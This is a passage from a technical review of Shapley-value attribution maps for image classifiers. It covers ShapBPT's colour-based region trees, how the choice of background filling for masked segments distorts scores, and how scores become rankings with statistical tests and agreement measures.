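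*ShapBPT*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, keeps the recursion and the query budget of the Partition explainer but replaces the rectangles with regions that follow the image's colours. It builds the tree from the bottom up. At the start every pixel is its own region, and the program repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance

(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

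until one region covers the whole image. All three quantities describe the region that the merger would create. The colour range is the difference between the highest and lowest values in a colour channel, squared and added up over the channels. The sequence of mergers, read backwards, gives the cuts.

For example, two neighbouring patches of grass, each 20 by 20 pixels, might have a combined colour range of 10 in each of three channels, which gives a distance of 300 × 800 × √120, or about 2.6 million. A patch of grass and a patch of a dog's ear, each 10 by 10 pixels, might have a combined range of 60 in each channel, which gives a distance of 10,800 × 200 × √60, or about 16.7 million. The two patches of grass merge first, although each has four times the area.

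The area term keeps the tree roughly balanced, so relevant regions don't end up at the bottom of a long chain of cuts. In a test on 100 images with 100 queries each, leaving out the perimeter lowered the best overlap with the object's outline by 3.8%, while leaving out colour lowered it by 24.4%.

The paper says that the program next splits the region with the largest total score. ShapBPT's *Source code for shap_bpt.shap_bpt* instead ranks regions by the absolute weighted change in output, as SHAP does. A rule based on the signed total would leave regions with strong evidence against a class until last.

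*ShapBPT* reports seven experiments:

| Model | What the maps had to explain | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | the label of an ImageNet photograph | 574 |
| An ideal linear model | the share of the object that is visible | 574 |
| SwinViT, a vision transformer | the label of an ImageNet photograph | 621 |
| Yolo11s, an object detector | a detected object | 274 |
| A convolutional network | brown hair or eyeglasses in a portrait | 400 |
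| VAE-GAN, a network that reconstructs images | defects in hazelnuts | 280 |
| ViT-Base16, a vision transformer | the label of an ImageNet photograph | 593 |

(The appendix gives two other counts for the portraits, 106 and 436.) The colour tree and the rectangular tree each used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries per image. Two of the four measures were forms of the insertion and deletion tests. The other two compared the map with a hand-drawn outline, one using the average IoU over all thresholds and the other using the IoU at the best threshold.

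On average over the seven experiments, the colour tree beat the rectangular tree and the other methods on all four measures. It already beat most of its competitors with 100 queries. For ResNet50, however, the rectangular tree did slightly better on the insertion test and worse on the deletion test.

The paper also includes a preference study with 20 graduate students who knew machine learning but were not experts in explanation methods. Each student ranked four unlabelled maps for each of the same four pictures (a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench) by how much the maps helped them understand the prediction.

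| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangular tree | 6% | 3.24 |

The students clearly preferred ShapBPT to the rectangular tree (p = 0.00008). Its lead over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) was not significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the paper describes the study as small and preliminary. The students said they liked crisp maps with little noise, which is a judgment about how the maps look.

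### Does a better outline mean a better explanation?

Objects usually differ in colour from their surroundings, so regions that follow colour edges will match hand-drawn outlines better than rectangles do. But those regions may not match the parts of the image the classifier used. If a network recognizes dogs by the head alone, a map of the whole dog still has a higher IoU with the hand-drawn outline than a map of the head does.

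*ShapBPT* acknowledges that a network may have learned something other than the outlined object, but argues that this doesn't bias the comparison because every method is tested under the same conditions. That argument isn't convincing, because shared conditions can still favour one method over another. Here they favour any method whose regions tend to match whole objects, whether or not the network relied on the whole object.

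The paper also replies with its experiment on the ideal model, which it calls "fully unbiased". This model outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the object's outline is the correct answer by definition. The colour tree beat the rectangular tree at every budget tested, and the rectangular tree needed many more queries to reach similar scores.

This answers the objection that the outline may be the wrong target, but only for a special kind of model, in which each pixel of the object adds the same amount whatever else is visible, so segments don't interact. For such a model, the Owen values equal the Shapley values on any tree, and with enough queries both trees would produce the same perfect map. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each tree approximates an outline. It can't show the dependence on grouping seen earlier, where half a dog scored 1/2, 1/4 or zero,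 because that happens only when segments interact.

The ideal model also relies on a region whose outline mostly follows colour edges. A harder test would use an equally simple model that relies on a square patch covering part of the dog and part of the grass. The rectangular tree would probably perform as well on that test, and might perform better.

The insertion and deletion tests, which don't use outlines, give better evidence that the colour tree suits real networks. On SwinViT, the maps from all the other methods gave a lot of weight to the scenery, while ShapBPT's maps concentrated on the object. The paper treats this as a sign of clearer maps, although a network might be using the scenery. But ShapBPT also did best on the insertion and deletion tests for this network, so its maps were probably closer to what affected the output, at least for the budgets and the background used.

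A ShapBPT map can show a crisp outline even if the classifier did not detect it, because the tree is complete before the first query. The classifier's outputs only determine which regions the program divides and how it colours them. Giving the network random weights and recomputing the map is one way to test how much of the map comes from the tree. Teneggi and colleagues did this on the images with crosses, and the maps from every method they tested, including the Partition explainer, became incoherent. ShapBPT's experiments don't include this check, which matters more for a tree drawn from the image than for one made of rectangles.

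## The background that stands in for a missing segment

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, need a value for every pixel, so a program that hides a segment has to fill the space with something. The fill affects the scores, as the white paint did in the strawberry demonstration, and can change even their sign and order.

### Three definitions of absence

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways of handling missing segments, each of which gives a formula for v(S). In these formulas, x is the photograph, f is the classifier's output for the chosen class, and b is a background image.

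- **One fixed filling:** v(S) = f(x inside S, b outside S).
- **An average over fillings:** v(S) = E[f(x inside S, b outside S)], where the average runs over many backgrounds b, drawn regardless of what is visible.
- **The expectation given the visible pixels:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X matches x inside S], where the average runs over all images X that share the visible pixels, weighted by how common they are.

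An invented wolf detector shows how far apart these can be. It outputs 1 if the ground is snow and 0 otherwise, and ignores the animal. The photograph shows a wolf on snow and has two segments, the animal and the ground. Half of all the photographs in the collection have snow, but 90% of those with a wolf do. With the ground visible, v is always 1. The other values depend on the filling:

| Filling | v with nothing visible | v with only the animal visible | Animal's score | Ground's score |
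|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White, which affects the detector like snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over other photographs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expectation given the visible pixels | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

All these scores are exact Shapley values. Filling the missing segments with white gives a score of zero to the only segment the detector uses. The conditional expectation gives 0.2 to an animal that the detector ignores, because seeing a wolf makes snow more likely. If wolves stood on snow only half the time, the last two rows would be identical. Sarpong and Commey point out that, in general, the average and the conditional expectation agree only when the features are independent.

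### Where the common fillings belong

Fixed fillings include black, white, grey, the mean colour of the image, the mean colour of each segment, and a blurred copy of the photograph. The last three depend on the photograph, but the program can still compute the whole background before it hides anything, and a segment's filling stays the same whatever else is visible. A randomly chosen colour is also a fixed filling unless the program repeats the draw and averages the outputs.

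Inpainting fills a gap using the visible pixels around it. A generative inpainter, a network trained to complete pictures, produces one plausible completion, which is a rough substitute for the conditional expectation. If an inpainter always filled in the most likely ground next to the wolf, it would produce snow, and v would be 1 instead of 0.9.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) classifies explanation methods by how they remove features. It lists LIME for images as replacing them with default values and Kernel SHAP as averaging over different fillings. But Kernel SHAP often uses a fixed filling when it explains photographs. DIANNA, for example, gives Kernel SHAP a reference in which every segment is hidden, and paints hidden segments a single colour.

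The tools also have different defaults. LIME fills a missing segment with that segment's mean colour (Sokol and Flach, 2020, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*). DIANNA uses the mean colour of the whole image. SHAP's image masker has no default, so the user must supply pixel values, a blur, or one of two inpainting routines, "inpaint_telea" and "inpaint_ns". These are older algorithms that extend the surrounding colours into the gap without a trained network. One of SHAP's examples uses "inpaint_telea" with the Partition explainer and 500 queries. A paper that reports using "SHAP with default settings" on photographs has therefore not specified its value function.

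### The blind spot

A fixed filling cannot reveal the importance of a segment that already looks like it. Suppose that segment i matches the background b at every pixel, and let S be any coalition without i. The masked images for S and for S ∪ {i} can differ only in the pixels of segment i. One image takes these pixels from b and the other from x, but the pixels are the same. The two images are therefore identical, and

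v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = 0

for every S. The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of these differences, so it is zero. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds even for a classifier that looks at segment i and nothing else.

In images of white handwritten digits on black, for example, an open 4 differs from a 9 mainly by the gap at the top. If hidden segments are filled with black, hiding the gap doesn't change the image, so the gap's Shapley value is zero even if the classifier's decision depends on it. Kernel SHAP's estimate may differ slightly from zero because of sampling error, which makes this failure harder to recognize.

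Filling each segment with its mean colour creates the most blind spots, because it leaves evenly coloured segments unchanged. Sokol and Flach warn that such segments may be impossible to hide, and that they are common in out-of-focus backgrounds. Smaller segments also tend to be more uniform, so a finer partition makes the problem worse.

### A linear model with four backgrounds

Suppose a model's output is the brightness of one segment plus twice the brightness of another. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the first segment has a brightness of 0.8 and the second 0.3. Because the segments don't interact in this model, each one's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its brightness and the background's.

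| Background brightness | First segment (weight 1) | Second segment (weight 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1 (white) | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

With a black background, both segments count in favour of the output and the first matters more. With white, both count against it, and the second has seven times the effect of the first. Ranking by signed score would still put the first segment on top, because −0.2 is greater than −1.4. With a background of 0.3, the second segment falls into the blind spot, although it has the larger weight. All four rows meet the conditions in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which assumes the filling has already been chosen.

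Painting the second segment black lowers the output by 0.6, and painting it white raises the output by 1.4. Both results are correct, but they compare the segment with different backgrounds. A caption such as "this region supports the class" is incomplete because it doesn't state which background was used.

Averaging the maps from several background colours avoids having to choose one. Because the Shapley formula is linear in v, the averaged map contains the exact Shapley values for the averaged value function. Here, averaging the black and white maps gives 0.3 and −0.4, the same as a mid-grey background. But a segment with a brightness of 0.5 would then score zero, because its effects against black and white cancel. For this model, averaging therefore only changes which brightness scores zero. For a nonlinear classifier, the effects need not cancel, so averaging can reveal a segment that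 a single colour misses.

### What real classifiers do with masked images

A filling can fail by leaving the evidence visible or by adding something that the classifier reacts to. Sokol and Flach illustrate the first problem with a photograph of a husky, which a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they filled each segment except one with that segment's mean colour, the probability was still 77%. Filling them with black instead lowered it to 9%. The patches of mean colour kept enough of the edges and shading to look like a blurred dog.

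They then tested Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 5 to 40 SLIC segments. They hid increasing numbers of segments, with 20 random selections at each step, and measured the change in the probability of the original class. They filled the hidden segments with black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each segment, or each segment's mean colour. The first seven had very similar effects. The mean colour changed the probability less, and the gap widened as the number of segments grew. Sokol and Flach recommend against using the mean. Their advice also applies to SHAP, because the experiment tests the masks rather than LIME's way of scoring them.

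However, a large fall in probability doesn't prove that a filling removes information cleanly, because the black patches could also have confused the network. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a freight car whose probability fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of it. Greying out the scenery and leaving the car visible lowered the probability to 0.003.

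They also ran LIME on 200 images with 500 grey-masked versions of each. About 20.5% of the 100,000 masked images got one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). Jain, Salman and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-50 (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022). When they blacked out half of each image in squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the model's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. Predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent squares were blacked out first.

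These reactions can make the Shapley values more alike across segments. In the extreme case, hiding even one segment drops the class probability to zero. All the segments are then equally necessary, so with 50 segments each gets a fiftieth of the total, whatever it shows. Real networks are less extreme, but the closer they come to this, the more the scores reflect the damage done by the masks.

Jain and colleagues found a similar bias when they filled the missing squares with the dataset's average colour, random colours or random noise instead of black, and they found the same bias with SLIC segments. Very large patches reduced the bias, and so did blurring, but a blurred region still shows some of its content.

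Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much content different fillings leave behind. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outlined area in four ways and passed the resulting images to Inception v3.

| Filling inside the bird's outline | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generative inpainting | 8.9% |
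| Random noise | 4.4% |

Some of the remaining correct labels may come from the bird's silhouette or its habitat, which stayed visible. Random noise looks the least natural but hid the birds best, so a natural-looking background doesn't necessarily hide the evidence. Blurring was also weak when Agarwal and Nguyen applied it to whole pictures, as the class probability still averaged 0.32 across 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With that blur as the background, the starting value φ₀ would average 0.32, and the segments' Shapley values would account only for the rest of the class probability.

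### Eight colours, eight different maps

Jain and colleagues tested whether the background colour changes the explanation. They ran LIME on 10,000 ImageNet images with eight backgrounds, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. Each run used 1,000 masked images and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of highest-scoring patches using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

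For ResNet-50, the lists overlapped hardly more than random lists would. A 224 by 224 image has 196 such patches, so two random lists of 20 share about two. This is compatible with Sokol and Flach's finding that all fixed colours behave alike, because they measured the average fall in probability. Two colours can cause the same average fall while affecting different segments.

Some of the disagreement is probably estimation error, since 1,000 queries for 196 patches is only about five per patch. The figures also come from LIME, so although the network's sensitivity to colour carries over to SHAP, the amount of disagreement may not. Fewer, larger segments should make the maps more consistent, but Kernel SHAP gives a lot of weight to nearly empty images, in which the background colour fills almost the whole picture. A SHAP user can check how much the colour matters by explaining the same photograph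 twice, with missing segments filled first with black and then with white. Both runs need the same coalitions and, ideally, error bars.

### Dropping tokens

Vision transformers can leave out a region without painting over it. These networks cut the image into tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the tile's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues removed the tokens of hidden tiles before those layers, so no background colour entered the calculation.

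ViT-S, the transformer tested, often kept its original label when large parts of the image were missing. When the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. LIME's maps were identical across the eight colours because dropping tokens doesn't use a colour, so this agreement is not evidence of accuracy. The more informative comparison is with ViT-S given blacked-out pixels. It already showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

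This solution works only for networks that process tokens, and the user needs access to the network's inner steps. It also works poorly with segments, because their borders cut through tiles. Jain and colleagues dropped every tile that a hidden region touched. A tile on the border between two segments is then visible only when both segments are. If the tile has an effect of its own, the Shapley value splits that effect equally between the segments, even if one covers nine tenths of the tile.

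### Training the classifier on masked images

Masked images are no longer unusual inputs for a classifier trained on many of them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, and many more patches could then be removed before its predictions changed. LIME's maps for the retrained network also did better than random maps in a test that hides the top-scoring patches, but the results of such tests also depend on what replaces the hidden patches.

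Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. A more serious problem is that retraining produces a different network, whose map may not describe the original. This does not matter if people will use the retrained network.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction called MCal that needs much less computation. In one of their examples, a transformer detected a brain tumour in a scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when irrelevant areas were masked, even though the tumour was still visible. MCal adjusts the network's logits without changing the network itself. It replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of offsets. Both are trained so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's original prediction for the unmasked one.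 With m classes, there are m² + m numbers to learn, which is 6 for two classes but about a million for ImageNet's thousand.

The correction reduced the bias in medical images, text and tables, often more than retraining did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. The measure of bias was how far masking shifted the overall frequencies of the predicted classes. A classifier can keep those frequencies the same and still label individual masked images wrongly.

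Sridhar and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP on the brain scans. After the correction, each method's top-ranked regions, shown alone, better preserved the original prediction. But MCal is trained to preserve the original prediction on masked images, even when the mask covers the tumour, so the corrected model could do better on this test without any improvement in the ranking. As with retraining, the scores describe the corrected model and add up to its output, which can differ from the original model's output even for the unmasked scan.

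### Learning the background

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning a background from the network's behaviour. A good background should remove the joint effects that involve a hidden segment without creating new ones. The method measures these effects with the Harsanyi dividends that explained the grass's score, and searches for the background that makes the pattern of dividends simplest.

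The Shapley values of the function f = w(p − 2)(q − 3) at p = 3 and q = 4 depend on which values stand in for absent variables. If absence means p = 2 and q = 3, the output is zero when either variable is absent. The only effect is then a joint one of w, and each variable gets w/2. If absence means 1 for both, the output is 2w with both absent, −2w with only p present, −w with only q present, and w with both present. This choice replaces the single joint effect with three partly cancelling dividends, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair, so the Shapley values are −w for p and 0 for q.

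To test fillings on images, they divided 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs into 8 by 8 grids. They measured the strength of the effects that remained or newly appeared after masking, relative to the original image, after subtracting the amount caused by pure noise. Lower values are better.

| Images | Black | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
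| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The mean was the best of the three simple fillings for digits and the worst for photographs, so a filling that works well on one kind of image may not suit another. The learned background did best on both, but it was trained to do nearly the same thing that the measure tests. A better test used a decision tree that classifies digits and whose correct Shapley values follow from its structure. With the learned background, 96.8% of the values were correct, compared with about 93% for black, the mean and SHAP's usual averaging.

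The main practical drawback is the amount of computation, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Equating the simplest pattern with true absence is also a problem. To save time, the method looks for a background that keeps the effects of adding a variable small when few others are present. For a single image, a background identical to the image reduces all the effects to zero, so every segment gets a Shapley value of zero. Learning one background for many different images prevents this, but then simplicity alone no longer defines absence. The linear model has no interactions with any background, so simplicity in that sense can't help choose between black and white, even though they give opposite signs.

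### Generative inpainting

Agarwal and Nguyen replaced LIME's grey patches with the output of DeepFill, a generative inpainter, and called the result LIME-G. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the share of objects that the maps failed to locate fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. The deletion score, where lower is better, improved from 0.136 to 0.117. A third test, of whether a small crop around the highlighted area is enough for the classifier, showed almost no difference. The gains were modest, and the experiment did not include SHAP.

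The evidence on stability is mixed. *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, the supplement to Agarwal and Nguyen's paper, reports how well LIME's maps agreed across five runs of 500 masked images each. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) repeated the comparison with ten runs per image on 100 images and added a newer inpainter, LaMa. They measured agreement between the rankings of the ten strongest segments with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

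| Study and measure | LIME | LIME with DeepFill | LIME with LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Nguyen, rank correlation, 50 segments | 0.573 | 0.667 | not tested |
| Agarwal and Nguyen, rank correlation, 150 segments | 0.155 | 0.379 | not tested |
| Lindl and colleagues, Kendall's W | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |

Inpainting made the maps more stable in the earlier study but less stable in the later one. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Agarwal and Nguyen compared inpainting with grey, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with LIME's default, the mean colour of each segment. That default often leaves the object recognizable, so the outputs may vary less and be easier to fit. Lindl and colleagues also used LIME's usual settings, typically 1,000 masked images, and a different version of DeepFill. This version's pictures were further from real photographs than the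 flat patches were, with a Fréchet inception distance of 56.5 compared to 30.5, while LaMa scored 6.7. The measure compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are closer.

These figures measure agreement between repeated runs with the same filling. They don't show whether maps made with different fillings agree, or whether any map is right. A method that always returned the same arbitrary ranking would have a Kendall's W of 1.

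Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting is less stable because the content painted into one segment depends on which others are hidden. This should affect Kernel SHAP as well, because its sampling error comes from interactions between segments, and an inpainter can add interactions that the classifier alone doesn't have.

An inpainter can also restore what it was supposed to remove. In a photograph of three rose hips, the mask left small traces of them at its edges, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in from those traces. Hiding the segment then changed very little, much as in the blind spot. Lindl and colleagues solved this by extending the mask 8 pixels beyond the segment, but the wider mask also covers parts of neighbouring segments.

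Their strongest example is a picture of a band-aid. None of the maps made with eight simple fillings, including black and various averages of nearby colours, ranked the band-aid first, but the map made with LaMa did. In the crop test on 100 images, where lower scores are better, LaMa with an extension of 3 pixels had a mean score of −1.816, compared to −1.625 for ordinary LIME. However, they tried four extensions on the same images, and another scored only −1.692. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa, 9 with DeepFill and 4 with flat colours.

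DeepFill was trained to replace an object using the scenery around it. When Agarwal and Nguyen used it to replace the scenery around a bird instead, it filled the space with feathers and beaks. Kernel SHAP would be a harder test for inpainters than LIME, whose random masks hide about half of the segments on average. With 50 segments, Kernel SHAP puts about 11% of its weight on images that show only one segment, so the inpainter would have to generate nearly the whole picture from a fiftieth of it.

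### Realistic images or interventions

Researchers disagree about what the background that replaces a missing segment is for. One view is that masked images should resemble the classifier's training images, since its output on an image with greyed-out segments is little guide to how it handles photographs. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values fits this view, because it uses the classifier's expected output given the visible pixels. Masked images unlike the training images also leave explanations open to deliberate manipulation, as Sridhar and colleagues note.

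The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the classifier, which means changing its input and recording how the output changes. Sarpong and Commey describe the average over fillings as such an intervention. In the wolf example, the average correctly gives the animal a score of zero. The conditional score of 0.2 could lead someone auditing the detector to conclude wrongly that it had learned something about wolves.

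*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that the conditional expectation is also harder to estimate, which leaves more room for error. For photographs, the estimate usually comes from a second network, and its mistakes affect the scores. Ren and colleagues reject realism as a standard for judging the filling. They argue that networks work in different ways, so a strange-looking filling doesn't necessarily trigger abnormal features, and a reasonable-looking one may fail to remove the segment's information.

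Much of the dispute arises because the methods answer different questions. The conditional expectation measures how much the visible pixels reveal about the classifier's likely output, and the wolf is informative in that sense. Intervention is better for finding out which pixels the classifier uses, even though some of the masked images will be unrealistic. Agarwal and Nguyen present inpainting as a form of intervention, but it fills the gap with whatever usually accompanies the visible pixels, much as the conditional expectation does. If it paints snow beside every wolf, it will hide the detector's reliance on snow.

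A user who doesn't yet suspect the snow shortcut has no reason to choose a grey filling, which would expose it, over a white one, which would hide it. It is therefore safer to compute the map with several contrasting fillings, such as black, white and an inpainter. This takes 3,000 queries for three maps of 1,000 each, plus the time for inpainting. If a region scores high with one filling and near zero with another, the user can look at the masked images to see whether the filling resembles the region, restores it, or makes the picture hard to recognize.

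## From scores to an ordering of regions

People often read an attribution map to see which region matters most and which comes next. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information", and they typically looked at the top five to ten. The order of those features mattered to 18 of them, and the signs to 19. Of the 25 interviewed, 24 thought that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable.

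A Shapley value describes one segment. Putting segments in order takes further decisions, and several of them can change which region comes first.

### One set of scores, several orders

Segments can be ranked by their signed or absolute scores. If three segments score 0.30, 0.05 and −0.20, the signed ranking puts the third segment last, while the absolute ranking puts it second. Signed ranking orders segments by how much they support the class, and absolute ranking orders them by how much they affect the output in either direction. Krishna and colleagues choose the top features by absolute score.

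A segment's area can also affect the ordering. Suppose a patch of sky scores 0.20 and covers 40% of a picture, while a kite scores 0.10 and covers 2%. The kite contributes ten times as much per pixel. Kernel SHAP maps usually colour every pixel by its segment's whole score, so the sky looks stronger. The Partition explainer divides a region's credit among its pixels, so the kite would look stronger. The deletion test counts the pixels removed, so it favours removing the kite first.

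The order of regions also depends on the class being explained, though maps for different classes can look alike. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network to the pixels, to explain the classification of a chihuahua photograph. The maps for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and even "tennis ball" were hard to tell apart. A region's high rank in the chihuahua map therefore doesn't show why the network preferred that label to another.

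SHAP can address this by explaining the difference between two logits. Suppose the eyes score 2.0 for chihuahua and 1.9 for French bulldog, while the nose scores 1.0 and −0.5. The eyes rank first in the chihuahua map, but subtracting the bulldog scores leaves 0.1 for the eyes and 1.5 for the nose. These results are the Shapley values of the logit difference, because the Shapley formula is linear in v, and computing them takes no extra queries.

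The scale of the output is another choice. In the photograph with a head, a body and grass, the three segments get 57%, 35% and 7% of the total in probability, and 53%, 38% and 9% in log-odds. The order stays the same, and we can see why from the gap between two scores. For segments i and j in a picture with one other segment k, it is

φᵢ − φⱼ = ½ [v(i) − v(j)] + ½ [v(i, k) − v(j, k)]

For head and body, both brackets are 0.20, so the gap is 0.20. The head scores higher than the body whether or not the grass is visible, so no increasing rescaling of the output can reverse their order. The same holds for the other two pairs.

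When the brackets have opposite signs, the order of i and j can depend on whether v is measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose the probability is 0.50 for i alone and 0.40 for j alone, but 0.90 for i with k and 0.97 for j with k. In probability, i has the higher Shapley value by 0.015. In log-odds, j has the higher value by 0.44, because the gap between 0.90 and 0.97 is much larger on that scale than the gap between 0.40 and 0.50.

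Percentages make sense only when all the scores have the same sign. Scores of 0.3 and −0.4 add up to −0.1, so their shares would be −300% and 400%.

The order readers see in the colours also depends on the colour scale. If the darkest shade stands for 0.517, the grass has about an eighth of the full intensity and may look blank. If the scale stops at 0.30, the head and the body look identical. If each map's scale ends at its own highest score, the top region always gets the darkest shade, whether it scores 0.5 or 0.005.

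Sarpong and Commey argue that a ranking should come with the assumptions behind it. For photographs, these include the choice of segments and background, since changing either can reorder the regions, as earlier examples showed.

### When a gap is too small to rank

Sampling error can also put two segments in the wrong order. Take scores of 0.04 and 0.03 from 5,000 queries, each with a standard error of 0.0095. If the errors are independent, the gap of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.013. Even if the true gap is exactly 0.01, about 23% of repeated runs would reverse the order. (The batch method described earlier avoids the assumption of independence.)

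Testing whether the top segment truly ranks first is harder than comparing two segments chosen in advance, because the user picks the top segment after seeing the scores. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) uses a test that accounts for this selection. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the top segment passes at the 5% level if the gap between the two exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. By the 1/n rule, the gap of 0.01 would need about 35,000 queries to pass.

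Verifying the order of the segments means testing the top score against all the lower ones, then the second against those below it, and so on until a test fails. Verifying only which segments belong in the top k means testing each segment inside the group against each one outside it. Suppose the three highest scores are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.12, each with a standard error of 0.02. The difference between two scores then has to exceed about 0.055 to pass the test. The order of the first two segments is uncertain, but both clearly belong in the top two.

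Goldwasser and Hooker tried these tests on five tabular datasets, using Kernel SHAP and a method that samples marginal contributions. The tests assume independent errors, which Kernel SHAP doesn't guarantee, but the error rate stayed within the chosen limit in all 60 settings. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, the tests could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level for over a quarter of the inputs. That share doesn't carry over to photographs, where the gaps between scores and the number of model queries differ, but the tests can be applied to segment scores.

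Adding queries until the leading region pulls ahead produces false winners too often, because each check is another chance for a region to lead by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore use a stricter test when the program checks repeatedly as it samples.

Two segments can each be tied with a third without being tied with each other. With scores of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22 and a required lead of 0.055, the second segment is tied with both the first and the third, but the first is clearly above the third. Ranges of ranks describe this better than groups of ties: 1–2 for the first segment, 1–3 for the second and 2–3 for the third. Segments that Kernel SHAP's feature selection dropped belong in a separate list of unscored segments.

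### Measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete orders. For m segments without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a segment's ranks in the two orders. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With ties, each tied segment gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

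Spearman's correlation weights the top and bottom of the list equally. With five segments, swapping the first two lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and so does swapping the last two. With 50 segments, the correlation may depend mostly on the order of segments whose scores are barely distinguishable from zero.

Top-k overlap is the number of segments that two top-k lists share, divided by k. Krishna and colleagues call this feature agreement. Their stricter rank agreement counts only the shared segments that have the same position in both lists. If one run ranks segments A and B first and second and another run reverses them, the top-two overlap is 1 and the rank agreement is 0. Two random top-k lists from m segments have an average overlap of k/m, which is 0.2 for top-ten lists from 50 segments and 0.67 for top-two lists from three.

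Kendall's W measures the agreement among r orders at once. For each segment, add up its ranks across the orders, and let D be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

W = 12D / [r²(m³ − m)]

If three runs give the orders ABC, ABC and BAC, the rank totals for A, B and C are 4, 5 and 9, D is 14 and W is 0.78. The average Spearman correlation between the runs is (rW − 1)/(r − 1), or 0.67 here. Interpreting W therefore requires knowing the number of runs, r. A W of 0.7 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.67 for ten runs, but only 0.4 for two.

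### Agreement between runs and between methods

Vermeire and Martens ran SHAP and LIME ten times on each of 100 cat photographs, using quickshift to segment the images and MobileNet V2 to classify them. For each image and method, they divided the number of segments that appeared in all ten explanations by the number that appeared in at least one. This ratio averaged 59.99% for SHAP and 68.25% for LIME.

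This measure is strict, because one differing run can lower it sharply. Suppose that each explanation has two segments, and that nine runs give the same two while the tenth replaces one of them. Of the three segments that appear, only one is in every explanation, so the stability is 33%, although the average top-two overlap between pairs of runs is 0.9. Still, the differences between runs can be visible. On the chihuahua photograph, with 37 segments and 1,000 masked images per run, three SHAP runs highlighted the nose, part of an eye and the forehead, respectively.

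Krishna and colleagues compared different methods on 1,449 photographs and a ResNet-18. With hand-annotated segments, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely:

| Measure | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.898 |
| Top-k overlap | 0.954 |
| Rank agreement | 0.848 |
| Overlap counting only segments with the same sign | 0.922 |

These segments outline whole objects, so a photograph has few of them, and 100 masked images per explanation were enough for stable scores. With few segments, two methods are also more likely to agree by chance. Methods that agree this well on a few objects could still disagree about 50 SLIC segments.

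The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two methods that score single pixels from the network's gradients, was only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely a method divides the image. However, the comparison changes both the methods and the units they score, so it can't separate the two effects.

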